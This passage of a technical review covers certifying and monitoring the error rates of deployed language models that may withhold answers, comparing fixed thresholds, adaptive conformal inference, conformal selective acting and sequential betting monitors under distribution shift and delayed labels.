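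### How fixed thresholds fare

Most developers will not reweight or recalibrate at first, so it matters how well an unchanged threshold works. Kotte's paper on certifying language models tests this with open models that extract names or answer questions. When the test data came from later in the datasets than the calibration data, a fixed threshold failed to stay within its limit in 15 of 25 settings. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, the share of settings over the limit rose from 8% to 56%.

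Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied models that choose from a list of options, such as software that routes a customer's message to the right department. They trained a score to predict whether the model is wrong, then used *Learn then Test* to certify a threshold on that score, at a 10% limit and 90% confidence. Nine test sets differed from the calibration data in subject, frequency of the correct options or wording of the list. Each model had three training runs and therefore 27 tests, although the runs shared their test questions.

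With Qwen3-0.6B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 4 of the 27 tests, and the model answered 33% of the shifted inputs on average. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 6 tests, and the model answered 60%. The guarantee does not cover unknown kinds of shift, but for comparison, a valid guarantee at 90% confidence would allow about three failures in 27 tests. With a plain confidence score, certified in nearly the same way, the error rate exceeded the limit in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one.

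When the limit was 5%, the full method stayed within it in every test because it answered almost no shifted inputs (0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger). Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous. On two of the test sets, no threshold could have helped much, because even among the 5% of answers in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident, 30–60% were wrong.

Recalibrating on the new kind of input works better, if the developer can get labels for it. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) moved a Qwen3-8B model from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, Omni-MATH, and used conformal risk control on problems from the new set to choose when the model should withhold its answer. The share of problems with a wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 5.8%, below the target of 6.5%. But the model now answered only 16.6% of the problems correctly. About a quarter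 of the answers it gave were still wrong, because the target limited wrong answers as a share of all problems, including unanswered ones.

### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't assume anything about how the inputs change. Kotte applies it to systems that may decline. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold, and each input moves the threshold a little. With a limit of 10% and a step size γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A correct answer, or an input that the system declines, lowers it by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. (Kotte's printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make the system bolder after each mistake.)

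After T inputs, the total movement of the threshold is γ times the number of wrong answers minus γ × T × limit. Dividing by γT gives

share of inputs with a wrong answer = limit + (final threshold − starting threshold) / (γT).

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so as long as the threshold stays in that range, the share after T inputs is within 1/(γT) of the limit. For γ = 0.01, that is one percentage point after 10,000 inputs. The result follows from simple algebra and holds even if an opponent picks the inputs.

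In Kotte's test with later data, the fixed threshold broke its limit in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in just one. When difficult examples became more common, the adaptive threshold broke its limit in under 12% of settings. It did not help when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, for example moving from news text to social media posts. Fixed and adaptive thresholds both broke the 10% limit in 14 of 16 runs, and in the remaining runs the models declined almost everything. The models got 40–84% of the new examples wrong, so even with perfect confidence scores they would have had to decline between a third and four fifths of them to meet the limit.

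The algebra still allows a lot of harm. Suppose that after a shift every answer is wrong. The threshold rises until the system stops answering, then drifts down until the system answers again, gets it wrong and stops. The system settles at answering one input in ten, so exactly 10% of inputs get a wrong answer, as intended, even though none get a correct one.

A limit on the average failure rate guarantees very little about any single slice. If the limit is 1% of all traffic and there are 20 equally common slices, the system can fail on 20% of the inputs in one slice as long as it never fails in the others. Giving each slice its own adaptive threshold fixes this only in the very long run, because after 300 inputs the margin 1/(γT) is still 33 percentage points. A limit on the average also doesn't restrict when failures happen. Under a 1% limit, a system that gets 10,000 queries may fail on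 100 of them, all on the same afternoon.

Kotte proves that part of this weakness comes from the feedback. If the operator learns only whether released answers were right, and the inputs can change in any way, no method that ever answers can guarantee that it will stay within its limit at every moment. So the operator also has to check some of the answers the system withheld. A monitor with this fuller feedback stayed within the limit in all 16 runs, but it didn't certify any of them.

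### Keeping the limit at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, want a limit that holds throughout, for operators such as a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% wrong answers on its own stream of questions. An early cluster of failures would already break such a contract, and a good average later doesn't undo it. Their method extends the bets behind e-values to a stream of inputs:

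1. Fix a list of 15 confidence thresholds, and give each a capital of 1 and an equal share of the error allowance.
2. After each input, every threshold that would have let the answer through bets that its error rate is below the limit. A correct answer increases its capital and a wrong one reduces it.
3. A threshold gets a certificate when its capital reaches 1 divided by its share of the allowance. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold, and declines everything while there is none.
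4. If conditions may change, divide time into periods. At the start of each one, cancel all certificates and begin again.

As with the earlier bets on the average risk, the operator can check the capital after every input. The guarantee for the error rate among released answers still includes a margin, which shrinks as more answers are released. The guarantee also assumes that looser thresholds are never safer and that conditions change little within a period.

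Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 simulated streams of questions from eight benchmarks in medicine, finance, law and other fields. The error rate never exceeded the limit, and the system answered between 29% and 72% of the questions at the limits they highlight. They then tested 16 deliberately difficult question orders, with ten streams for each.

| Method | Streams that broke the limit (of 160) | Orders in which it answered nothing (of 16) |
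|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| *Learn then Test* | 40 | 10 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Answering every question | 160 | 0 |

These results contradict their claim that their method is the only one that is both valid and answers in every setting, since it answered in only 7 of the 16 difficult orders. The more useful finding is that any method in their comparison that kept the limit in all 160 streams declined everything in some of the orders.

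Their setting is also easier than most, because an automatic rule checks every answer, including those the system withholds, and never makes a mistake. If the result came before release, the hospital could withhold the answers that fail. The method is useful when the result comes later, but that delay leaves more time for an outdated certificate to cause harm.

### Monitoring after release

The operator of a deployed system can use the same kind of bet to raise an alarm. An ordinary test repeated every day will eventually give a false alarm, because each repetition is another chance for one. A sequential test such as this bet limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

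To detect when a slice's risk goes above 1%, the operator can bet on failures, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it by 3 after each failure and by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98 after each success. At a risk of exactly 1%, the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, and at a lower risk it loses money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5% if the risk stays at or below 1%.

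With 20 slices, the union bound applies again. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm, each slice gets 0.25%, and the alarm sounds when a slice's capital reaches 400. If a slice's risk is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after at least 455 graded inputs on average, about twice the 228 for a single slice with the full 5%.

A long safe period delays the alarm. After 1,000 successes in a row, capital that started at 1 has fallen to about a billionth, and it then takes about 1,550 inputs at a risk of 3% to get back to 1. Monitors that track the average risk since release have a similar problem. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which computes a lower bound on that average, valid at any time, and compares it with the risk before release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution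 Shifts* (2026) also tests an average since release. If a slice has a risk of 0.1% for its first 10,000 inputs and 3% from then on, its average doesn't pass 1% until 4,500 inputs after the change, even if the operator knows the average exactly.

The remedy is to restart the bet from time to time and reserve part of the allowance for every restart. Khosravi and Huo give period j a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the total, and these fractions never add up to more than 1, however many periods follow. The first period gets 61% of the allowance and the tenth gets 0.6%. In the example with 20 slices, the average delay at a risk of 3% is at least 493 graded inputs in the first period and 843 in the tenth. An operator who instead accepts a steady rate of false alarms, say one a year, can avoid this growth in delay.

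For systems that may decline, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs one such bet for each candidate threshold, so the operator can see which thresholds still appear safe.

### Waiting for labels

All these tests need someone to grade real inputs. Suppose a slice gets 1,000 inputs a day, and reviewers grade a random 50 of them two weeks later. If the risk jumps to 3%, collecting 455 grades takes about nine days, so the alarm comes 23 days after the jump. By then the system has failed about 690 times, three times as often as the limit allows. Grading 200 inputs a day would cut the 23 days to just over 16, but only grading inputs sooner can bring it below 14. The sample must also be random. User complaints arrive sooner, but they miss the failures that users don't notice.

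Unlabelled inputs can give a much earlier warning. Saeed and colleagues simulated a sudden switch to new subjects or new kinds of request, and several detectors caught nearly every switch, the fastest within about a dozen inputs. When the only change was in how often each option was correct, no detector based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the inputs detected it. Comparing how often the model chose each option revealed this change in 95–99% of the streams, but the false-alarm rate was 6–10%, above the 5% limit they had set.

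An alarm of this kind doesn't show whether the change is harmful, and no such detector can pick up a change in the correct answers. The response to an alarm may also be too weak. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm. On MMLU, the share of streams over the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one.

### When a certificate should lapse

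The formula for an upper bound contains no date, so the operator has to decide when a certificate stops counting, preferably before issuing it.

Any change to the model, the prompt or the tools it can use should end every slice's certificate, unless the operator has measured how many answers changed. If the correct answers change, for example because of new medical guidance, the certificates of the affected slices should end. An alarm about one slice's risk need only end that slice's certificate, but it is also a reason to check whether other slices share the cause. A certificate that allows for shifts up to Γ = 3 should lapse when any part of the slice more than triples its share of the slice.

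The absence of an alarm does not justify extending a slice's certificate. A rarely used slice may collect so few graded inputs that its monitor would be unlikely to trigger an alarm even if the risk had tripled. If the certificate has an expiry date, the slice loses it on that date unless new data support renewal.

Each renewal also uses up part of the error allowance. Suppose the developer renews all 20 certificates every week and wants 95% confidence that none of the 1,040 issued in a year is false when issued. Each slice then needs 990 clean inputs a week at a 1% limit, compared with 597 for a single round of 20. The weekly total is 19,800 graded inputs. For most slices, the developer will therefore have to choose between a looser limit, a longer interval between tests and a system that declines to answer.
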